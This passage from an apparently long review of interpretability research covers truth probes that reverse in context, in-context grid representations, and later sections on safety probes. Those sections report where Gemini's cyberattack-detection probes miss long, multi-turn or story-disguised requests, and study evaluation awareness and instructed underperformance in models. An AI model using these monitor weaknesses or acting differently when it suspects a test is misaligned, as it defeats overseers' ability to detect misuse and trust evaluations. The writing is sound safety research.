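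In this account, a given push always moves the total the same way. Lampinen and colleagues saw this after the consciousness conversation, but not after the one about chakras. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Bigelow and colleagues steered towards personas and Lampinen and colleagues steered towards "Yes". Still, the chakra result suggests that a context can sometimes change what a push does, as well as how much evidence it has to overcome.

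### Whether the direction changed its content

At the end of the chakra conversation, true answers to generic questions about sound and space still scored higher than false ones along the "factual" direction. This counts against describing the reversal as a change in the direction's meaning from "true" to "false".

A more complicated change of content would fit the results. The direction may have come to mean "fits what this conversation has established, or general knowledge if the conversation hasn't touched on it". But it could have meant that all along. Without a conversation, only general knowledge applies, so this content and plain truth predict the same scores.

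The direction could equally have meant "true" throughout. In that case, the model came to misrepresent false claims about chakras as true, like the thermometer in direct sun. This is the disjunction problem again, and the scores alone don't determine which interpretation is correct.

A theorist who explains content by functional role would ask how the rest of the model uses a claim's position along the direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports an experiment in which moving a premise along a direction for truth also moved related hypotheses along it, so the model's processing of one sentence depended partly on the position of another. Researchers could repeat this experiment before and after the chakra conversation. If moving a claim towards "factual" still made its consequences look more factual after the conversation, the direction would have kept its role even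 though its readings had changed. If it made the consequences look less factual, there would be a good case that the direction's content had changed.

Some evidence suggests that directions for truth keep their effects when context is added. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that context changes the angle and length of the vectors that separate true from false. Steering along such vectors still switched the models' true/false labels in almost all cases, with or without context, except in Qwen. This makes it unlikely that context generally reverses the directions' role, but a conversation as strange as the one about chakras might still do so.

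### Whether the probe ever tracked factuality

Perhaps the direction's content was never factuality. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and true answers usually differ from false ones in other ways too. For example, they may be more probable or comply better with the user's request.

Probes for truth can reverse without any conversation. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), at an early layer, some probes fitted on simple affirmative statements classified those statements almost perfectly but got the negated versions almost entirely backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* also found that irrelevant context could noticeably shift a sentence's position along a truth direction.

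A probe can fail even when the activations contain information about truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), existing and newly fitted probes failed on certain kinds of lie, including sycophantic ones. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a shared direction existed.

The best evidence that Lampinen and colleagues might have found the wrong direction comes from tests of lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They placed each question's true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt.

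They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, an earlier probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied scored 0.901 when only the false answers had the character prompt and the true ones had an ordinary prompt, but 0.328 when both had the character prompt. Their own probe scored 0.980 in the first case and 0.976 in the second. It also scored at least 0.900 on the two other models they tested, including Gemma 3 27B.

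In another of their tests, the user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the false answers higher, which suggests that these probes tracked compliance with instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this by training their probe partly on questions where the prompt calls for the wrong answer.

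That is very close to the opposite-day control, so compliance alone probably doesn't explain the chakra result. But Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probes differently, using statements as well as questions and taking activations from the marker that ends the reply. They also used short prompts, whereas the chakra conversation could have changed the model's activations at many points.

The obvious next experiment is to run their probe on the chakra conversation. If it ranked the true answers higher, information about the facts would still be present in Gemma's activations, and the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found must have tracked something else. A reversal would not prove that this information was gone, because the new probe may have its own weaknesses. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues'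 tests for misleading correlations, but scored 0.171 when both answers had the character prompt. Kretschmar and colleagues also found in *Liars' Bench* that deception probes can fail on new kinds of lies.

### Truth for the role being played

Lampinen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. With no conversation, the model plays a helpful assistant, and what that role holds true is mostly true. In the chakra conversation, it plays a spiritual teacher who believes in chakras. If the direction tracks what the role holds true, the probe never tracked factuality alone, but it did track more than a coincidental pattern in the training set.

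This explanation fits the argument between the two copies, where the facts stayed the same and only the speaker changed. It also fits the weak effect of stories, since a narrator doesn't have to believe the story. If the conversation had persuaded Gemma, the readings probably would not have followed whichever side was speaking. The explanation doesn't settle whether the model or the character would have the belief.

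In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that activations carry information about the current role. They prompted three models to play up to 275 characters, including a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each character. They defined the assistant axis as the difference between the model's average activation as its usual assistant and its average across the characters. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The conversation about Gemma's consciousness is a philosophical one about AI.

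Lu and colleagues predicted much of a reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect). A role that depends this much on the latest message could change from one turn to the next. That would help explain why the factuality reading swings during the argument, and why one exchange could partly restore it after the chakra conversation.

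They also devised an intervention that could test the explanation. If $u$ is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a minimum position on it, they replace each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - u \cdot \min(u \cdot a - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, this adds 3 along the axis. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Applying this at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous character, without reducing the models' overall performance on standard tests. Researchers could apply it to Gemma during the chakra conversation. If the true answers then scored higher again, that would support the role explanation. If Gemma behaved as usual but the false answers still scored higher, the claims in the conversation would be a more likely cause than the role.

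Other evidence suggests that playing a role isn't enough to reverse a truth probe's readings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures and tested claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Darwin would have accepted. With a detailed character prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character. Its truth readings were only slightly higher for false claims the character would have believed than for other false claims on the same topics, and the claims the character would have believed still read as false.

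Further training on answers in character also had little effect. It raised claims that the character would have believed by just 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. When a user objected that many experts disagree, these models stood by such claims only 14.2% of the time. Training on a narrow set of bad advice, which can make a model misbehave much more widely, had a larger effect. It raised false claims about historical evils by 0.28 and rotated the direction that best separated true statements from false ones. Unlike a conversation, though, that kind of training changes the weights.

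Sturgeon and colleagues also suggested a character indirectly, with up to 32 questions and answers about its life, and again the truth readings changed little. This is evidence against explaining the difference between the two sets of results by saying that a character prompt makes the pretence obvious, as a story does. The results may differ because the chakra conversation discusses the topic of the test questions at length, with the model apparently endorsing false claims about it, whereas a biography of Darwin need not mention the aether. If so, the direction may track what the speaker has committed to in the conversation more closely than what the character would believe. A researcher could tell these apart by having Gemma play a believer in chakras who talks only about football, and then asking about chakras.

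Teleosemantic theories can treat the reversal as either proper function or malfunction, depending on what they take training to have selected. Pre-training includes many texts by people with false beliefs, and predicting what such a person will write next requires keeping track of what that person accepts. If the direction persisted because it helped with this, it is functioning properly in the chakra conversation. If fine-tuning kept it because it helped the assistant give accurate answers, then scoring false claims as factual is a malfunction.

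The role explanation seems the most promising of the three for the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, if "role" includes what the speaker has already said. Von Klinski and colleagues' results make it likely that another direction tracks the facts more steadily, at least after short prompts. A model could represent both the role and the facts at once, as an actor knows both what the character thinks and what is really true. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the related idea that probes aimed at a model's current persona may carry over to new situations better than probes fitted directly on the raw activations.

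### Features labelled once and read everywhere

The same problem arises for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find many directions in a model at once without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of directions,

$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $z_j$ are zero for any given activation. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Paris" or "refusal". Afterwards they often apply the label wherever the feature is active.

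Lampinen and colleagues point out that this practice assumes a feature means the same thing throughout a context. They didn't test sparse autoencoders, so their results don't show that any particular feature changes its meaning. But suppose a feature behaves like their factuality direction, and someone labels it "true statement" after looking at short texts. In a long conversation about chakras, the feature could be active for false statements, and a monitoring program that relied on the label would miss them.

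Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, criticise a different assumption of sparse autoencoders. The standard training objective treats the features active at one position in a text as independent of those active at the next. In real models, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Activations also carried more information later in a text, although standard sparse autoencoders assume that roughly the same number of features will suffice at every position. They propose splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new.

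Their finding doesn't by itself show that features change their meaning. A feature for Harry Potter could be active throughout a page about him, which violates the assumption that positions are independent, and still represent Harry Potter every time. But they also show that an autoencoder with too few features available for an activation may describe very similar activations with different sets of features. The content could then stay the same while the feature that carries it changes, and an engineer who watched only the original feature would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing that content.

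Even a feature with a clear label can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the next-token scores changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features that helped with an operation on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word.

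We should expect this variation from a copying feature. Removing the feature makes the earlier word less likely, whether that word is "enlarged" or something else. The feature does the same thing each time, so "copies the earlier word" can be the right label in every context. A label that named one of the copied words would be wrong almost everywhere.

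## Words given new neighbours by the prompt

The chakra conversation moved answers along a direction that the model already had. A prompt can also arrange the activations for familiar words in a pattern that has nothing to do with their usual meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, produced such patterns from lists of ordinary nouns. (The title is short for "in-context learning of representations".)

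### A walk over a grid

Park and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated nouns at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then moved around the grid, each time to a word directly beside, above or below the current one. The prompt listed the words it visited, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", without mentioning a grid. The researchers scored each prediction by adding up the probabilities the model gave to all the valid next words. If the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.7.

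To see how the model arranged the words internally, they also averaged each word's activations over its appearances in the latest 50 words of the walk. They then plotted the sixteen averages in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In Llama 3.1 8B, their main model, the points formed a grid as the walk got longer, with each word near the words that the prompt had made its neighbours. Arditi (2026) replicated this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. After about 1,000 words the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid next words, and after 1,400 the plot showed a clear grid.

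Park and colleagues found similar results with a ring of ten words, a honeycomb of thirty, and four other models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruit. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

The model's prediction accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster once the context reached a certain length, which was longer for larger grids. The internal layout fitted the grid best shortly before the fast rise. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

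The results were more mixed for words that already have an order. Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days, put them on a new ring, and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it. The two directions of greatest variation in the model's activations still showed the calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. Yet the model's predictions followed the calendar only at first, and followed the new ring after enough context. So a model's predictions need not follow the most prominent arrangement in its activations.

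### Measuring the fit

Park and colleagues measured how well a layout fits a grid by its Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words. The energy falls if neighbours move closer together, but also if all the words do. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, corrected for this by dividing by the same sum over all pairs of words:

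$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt puts four words in a line, apple – bird – milk – sand, and each activation is a single number. The table shows the energy for two possible layouts.

| Positions of apple, bird, milk, sand | Sum over neighbours | Sum over all pairs | $E$ |
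|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 20 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 20 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

Random shuffling of the four positions would give 0.50 on average, because three of the six pairs are neighbours.

Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing onto one point, their two main directions reproduce a standard way of drawing the graph. In Llama, the two main directions matched this drawing of the grid with cosine similarities of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers suggested that the model carries out something like energy minimisation as it processes text, though a layout can have low energy without any such process.

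### Copying as a simpler explanation

Arditi proposes that the model copies earlier steps of the walk. It does this with attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text. Previous-token heads pass information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads find earlier places where the current word appeared and retrieve the word that followed. If "apple bird" appeared earlier in the walk, these heads together make "bird" more likely after the next "apple". Every step of the walk goes from a word to its neighbour, so a model that repeats earlier steps will always make a valid move, even if it doesn't represent the grid.

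The previous-token heads could also produce the grid in the plots. If the activation for a word takes in something of the word before it, then an average over many appearances mixes the word with all of its neighbours. Arditi simulated a single round of such mixing. He gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and added the mean of the vectors for its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

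The random vectors showed no structure, but the mixed ones formed a clear four-by-four grid.

The example of four words in a line shows why. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the energy starts at 0.50. After mixing, the vector for "apple" is apple + bird, the vector for "bird" is bird + ½ apple + ½ milk, and so on along the line. Neighbours now have more in common than other pairs, so the energy falls to 2/11, about 0.18.

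To test his proposal on Llama itself, Arditi switched off the heads that behaved most like induction heads or previous-token heads.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

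Without its main induction heads, the model kept the grid but predicted badly. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions.

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. After $l$ random draws from $n$ words, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once is $1 - ((n-1)/n)^l$. With 50 words and 50 draws, this is about 64%. The model's accuracy didn't follow this curve, which describes a copier that needs to see a word once, or the curve for a copier that needs to see it twice. But a model whose copying grows more reliable with each repetition might follow neither curve, so the comparison rules out only very simple copiers. Arditi acknowledges that his own account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

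### Whether the grid does any work

The grid could be a by-product of copying and still affect the predictions. Park and colleagues tested whether it affects them by shifting the last word's activation along the two main directions to another word's position. After the shift, the model's top prediction was a valid neighbour of that other word on the grid 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift.

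In a blog post titled *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) instead removed the layout by erasing the three directions that held most of it. The probability on valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions made no difference. When he also switched off the 32 strongest copying heads, the figure fell to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. He concluded that the model finds valid next words mostly by copying, and that the grid is part of how the copying heads work.

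Both interventions show that the directions matter, but it is less clear that the layout does. The same directions also help to distinguish the sixteen words from one another. A copying circuit needs information about the current word to look it up, so erasing that information would harm the circuit's predictions even if those predictions didn't depend on the distances between words.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that shared the same sixteen words, and in an even mixture both layouts appeared in the activations, along separate directions. They also took the activation at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a run on a ring prompt that ended with the same word. At a late layer, this transferred nearly all of the preference for grid neighbours,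 including neighbours that the ring prompt had never placed next to that word. But copying heads could already have retrieved those neighbours during the grid run. Their measure of fit, which should fall as the fit improves, also rose slightly for the ring as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828.

### Inert and deployable representations

A model can predict the next step of a walk by copying, so this task is a poor test of whether it uses a grid. Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at tasks in which the model has to do something else with what it has read. They call a representation deployable for a context if it helps cause the model's response there. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

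In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues changed only where the walk appeared. Chat software separates the user's message from the model's reply with special markers, and a developer can write the beginning of the reply for the model to continue. They put the walk either in this prefilled reply or in the user's message, with a request to predict the next word. They tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. All four models usually gave a valid next word when the walk was in the reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message. The layouts were about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

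Copying could explain this difference. In the prefilled reply, the input ends with a word from the walk, which an induction head can look up directly. In the other case, several markers separate the walk from the answer, so the model must first identify which word to look up.

In the second experiment, adaptive world modelling, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words related by a rule about grid positions, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it. The model had to infer the rule and complete a new pair. Since the words were arbitrary, it could apply the rule only if it represented their positions on the grid.

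The open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the four-by-four grid. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour of the given word would score 33%. For the two-step rule, the six pairs in the prompt contain twelve of the sixteen words, so a model that ruled out those twelve and the word in the question would have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

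The models could follow the rule when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Accuracy was then usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. Lepori and colleagues also compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The activations represented the layout less faithfully in the pairs, where the task required it.

The researchers gave the same task to four closed models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they had no difficulty with the rule. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. These models date from 2025, and their successors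 may do better.

### Prompts that put the grid to use

More recent work shows that a prompt can get a model to use a layout it would otherwise leave unused. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, with the words in different places, followed by pairs that obeyed the rule and a correct answer. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in nine open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4. It rose even when the examples came from graphs of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but their examples repeated the same words in the same places.

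The solved examples left the quality of the layout for the final walk about the same, as measured by its energy and by how accurately probes identified which words were neighbours. But the layout moved to different directions in the activations, so a probe fitted on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the layout and compared the damage with that from erasing unrelated directions. The extra damage from erasing the layout was greater when the prompt contained solved examples, which suggests that the model was relying on the layout more. The researchers caution that part of the gain in accuracy came from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that earlier pairs had used.

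A model can also adapt its representations over a long chain of reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, but only about a third when the actions were renamed with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. As it reasoned, its activations for a given action became more alike across different sets of names, and this similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

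Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged these later activations over the different sets of names and added them to early stages of new attempts. This raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points for some sets. In the first layers random vectors helped too, perhaps by weakening the ordinary meanings of the words, but from layer 20 onwards the averaged activations did best. The case for new content is stronger for an activation for "attack" that helps the model plan how to pick up a block than for "apple" after a random walk. However, the gains were small, and some control vectors also raised accuracy in later layers.

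### From a new shape to a new content

According to structural-correspondence theories, the layout could represent the grid because it mirrors the grid's structure, as distances on a street map mirror distances in a town. But mirroring isn't enough, since stains on a tablecloth could happen to mirror the same town without representing it.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore adds the condition that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains why it succeeds at its task. A walker exploits the map when she chooses the shorter of two routes because it is shorter on the map. The stains would represent the town only if somebody began to navigate by them.

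For the grid of words, this condition requires that how close two words are in the activations affects how the model treats them, in a way that helps it give correct answers. Evidence that the model needs the activations containing the grid isn't enough. When the model only continues a walk, copying explains most of its success, and the experiments that disturb the grid don't separate a word's position from its identity. When the walk is in the user's message, the grid seems to have no effect. The best evidence that the model uses the grid comes from the prompts with solved examples, where erasing the layout does more harm. So the prompt certainly changed the geometry, but on a structural theory it probably gave the geometry little or no new content unless something else in the prompt led the model to use it.

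A map in a drawer still represents the town, but people made it to be read and could take it out at any time. The model's layout has only just formed, and it may lie along directions that later layers can't read for the task at hand. Solved examples move the layout, which makes this more likely. The model can use a similar layout elsewhere in its activations, but that doesn't show that it could have used this one.

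Park and colleagues appeal to a functional-role theory, and such theories more readily allow that the prompt changes a word's content. After the walk, "apple" makes "bird" more likely, which changes its role even if copying fully explains the effect. But the change is small. Someone taught a party game in which players answer "apple" with "bird" has learned a rule about two words, and she still uses "apple" for the fruit. The weekdays kept their calendar order while gaining a new one, which suggests that the model adds a role without losing the old one. A researcher could test this by following the walk with a request for an apple recipe and seeing whether the activations for "apple" again affect the answer in the usual way.

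Even if a model uses the grid, the grid's structure may not determine what it represents. Suppose a warehouse and a museum each name sixteen rooms after the same nouns, in the same layout, and each sends the model an identical log of someone walking through them. As with the two products called Atlas, nothing inside the model differs. If the condition about use covers only what happens inside the model, it can't determine whether the grid represents the storerooms or the galleries. To say that the grid represents the warehouse, a theorist would have to appeal to where the log came from, or to the worker who finds the right storeroom by following the model's answer.

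## The same model in a test and in live use

The warehouse and the museum sent the model the same log, but the prompts researchers use to fit a probe seldom look like the ones users send. Users paste in whole code repositories, or make their request after ten messages about something else. A developer who finds a direction for "this person is asking for help with an attack" in the laboratory has to check whether it keeps that content in live use, and whether a probe can still detect it.

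### A probe for attacks, moved to longer prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. They trained most of their probes without very long prompts, because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They tested the probes on harmful requests placed among whole code repositories, and on innocent coding requests padded in the same way to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

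The simplest probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j.$$

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 3, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is (150 − 50)/100 = 1, so the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the average is about −0.998, so the probe doesn't flag it. A probe that takes the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens gives 3 in both cases.

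| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long innocent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe (a learned weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
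| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% |

Taking a maximum recovered most of the performance lost on long prompts, without any long prompts in training. It can also cause false alarms, because a longer text gives more chances for one high score. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long innocent prompts. Kramár and colleagues preferred the 10-token version. It made fewer errors overall when they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the error bars were wide.

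The two linear probes in the table learn their directions in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores. So the direction still detected the attacks in long prompts, but averaging the scores hid them. Kramár and colleagues put some harmful requests at the very start, before all the code. Self-attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the activations for these requests were the same regardless of how much code followed. The information was therefore still present in the activations when the averaging probe missed one of these requests.

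When conversations begin innocently and turn harmful over several messages, the earlier messages do change the later activations. The running-average probe caught most of these conversations, but it also flagged 75.41% of innocent conversations about security, compared with 16.78% of innocent short requests on the subject. Length may explain part of this increase. Another possible explanation is that the direction tracks talk of attacks rather than the intention to carry one out, just as a state that responds to angry messages may track only their wording.

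The short requests in the tests were sampled from real traffic, but the long prompts and conversations were synthetic, and no test set consisted of sessions in which the model used tools. The preferred probe also missed 42.46% of the requests disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### A direction for "this is a test"

A model might also represent the difference between a test and live use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and they worry about it because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than with users.

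In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model questions such as whether it was undergoing an evaluation, filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. The resulting probe scored 0.816 on the ranking measure that von Klinski and colleagues used for lie detectors, where guessing scores 0.5. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584, and one based on counting special characters scored 0.598.

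Researchers then applied the probe to four sets of prompts used to test models for deception. It classified all of the prompts about insider trading as tests, along with 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance and 80.59% of those involving role play, but only 37.04% of a set with shorter, more lifelike situations. It also tended to give test-like readings for mathematics questions from real users.

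The mathematics questions show a limit on any such probe. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for help with a problem copied from a standard test set, and a researcher tests the same weights with the same text. The activations are the same, so a state inside the model can track whether somebody is testing it only through clues in the input. A state that represents "this looks like a test" is correct in both cases, but one that represents "somebody is testing me" is wrong in the pupil's case.

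### The format of test prompts

The strongest objection to these probes is that they may detect only the format of test questions, such as a problem followed by four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying format and purpose separately. She had another model rewrite users' requests as test-style questions, and she used the opening lines of test dialogues as casually formatted test material. She trained one probe only on ordinary test questions and ordinary chats, and a second, "paired" probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

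| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests as typed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe tracked format almost perfectly but barely tracked purpose. It flagged almost none of the user requests that were rewritten in an academic tone but left in free form, so it was not responding to formal language.

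Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn about purpose if its training separates purpose from format. That may overstate what the paired probe learned, because she tested it on new prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. An opening line of everyday dialogue seems to contain nothing that would indicate a test, and a probe that recognised the style of that dialogue collection would score just as well.

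Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, addressed the objection by fitting their probe on 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task and differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator, so test format can't have shaped the resulting direction much. In six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated a set of honesty tests from real chats with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, although the score fell below chance at some layers of the Olmo models. The honesty tests and the chats still differed in topic, style and length, so separating them is weaker evidence about what the direction responds to than separating matched prompts would be.

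Paraphrasing the prompts is another control. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model scored 0.714, but the best score on Devbunova's prompts was only 0.622, so the models' own answers also depended heavily on format. Paraphrasing another set of questions reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe fitted to the model's activations on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. However, paraphrasing doesn't change a question's subject, and this probe was fitted on the same set of questions. Probes fitted on separate pairs of prompts scored at most 0.86 on that set, which suggests that some of the 0.98 came from features specific to the set.

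These controls make it unlikely that models represent only format here, but they don't show that any direction found so far specifically represents being tested.

### What steering changes

Most replies in these experiments contain no mention of a test. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each model's replies to the honesty tests expressed awareness of an evaluation. At least 93.9% of each model's replies got 0. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's reading and this rating never exceeded 0.19, roughly the same as for random directions.

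Pushing the activations towards the evaluation end of the direction raised the average rating by about 0.2 points in Olmo 3 32B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3 8B. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes, but this doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. The push might only make the model more likely to write about evaluation, just as pushing along a direction for "Paris" might make it write more about France.

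Effects on other behaviour are less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best feature from a sparse autoencoder recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so the gain had little to do with evaluation. Adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

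Nayan and colleagues got a clearer result by steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they steered towards "evaluation" and less often when they steered towards "deployment", by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. This is the opposite of what people fear from evaluation awareness, and it differs from the effect of changing the prompt. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0%. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2 7B.

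If the direction in Llama represented "somebody is grading this", steering towards it should have made the model more careful, as the sentence about a grader did on average. Instead, steering had an effect closer to that of telling Qwen2 that a situation was hypothetical. The direction may therefore represent something like "this isn't real", although comparing different models can't establish that.

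In one of Anthropic's models the effect went the other way. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions. One reading is that tests make this model look safer than it is. Another, also in the quoted passage, is that considering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right shouldn't be difficult. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

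### One prompt, two networks

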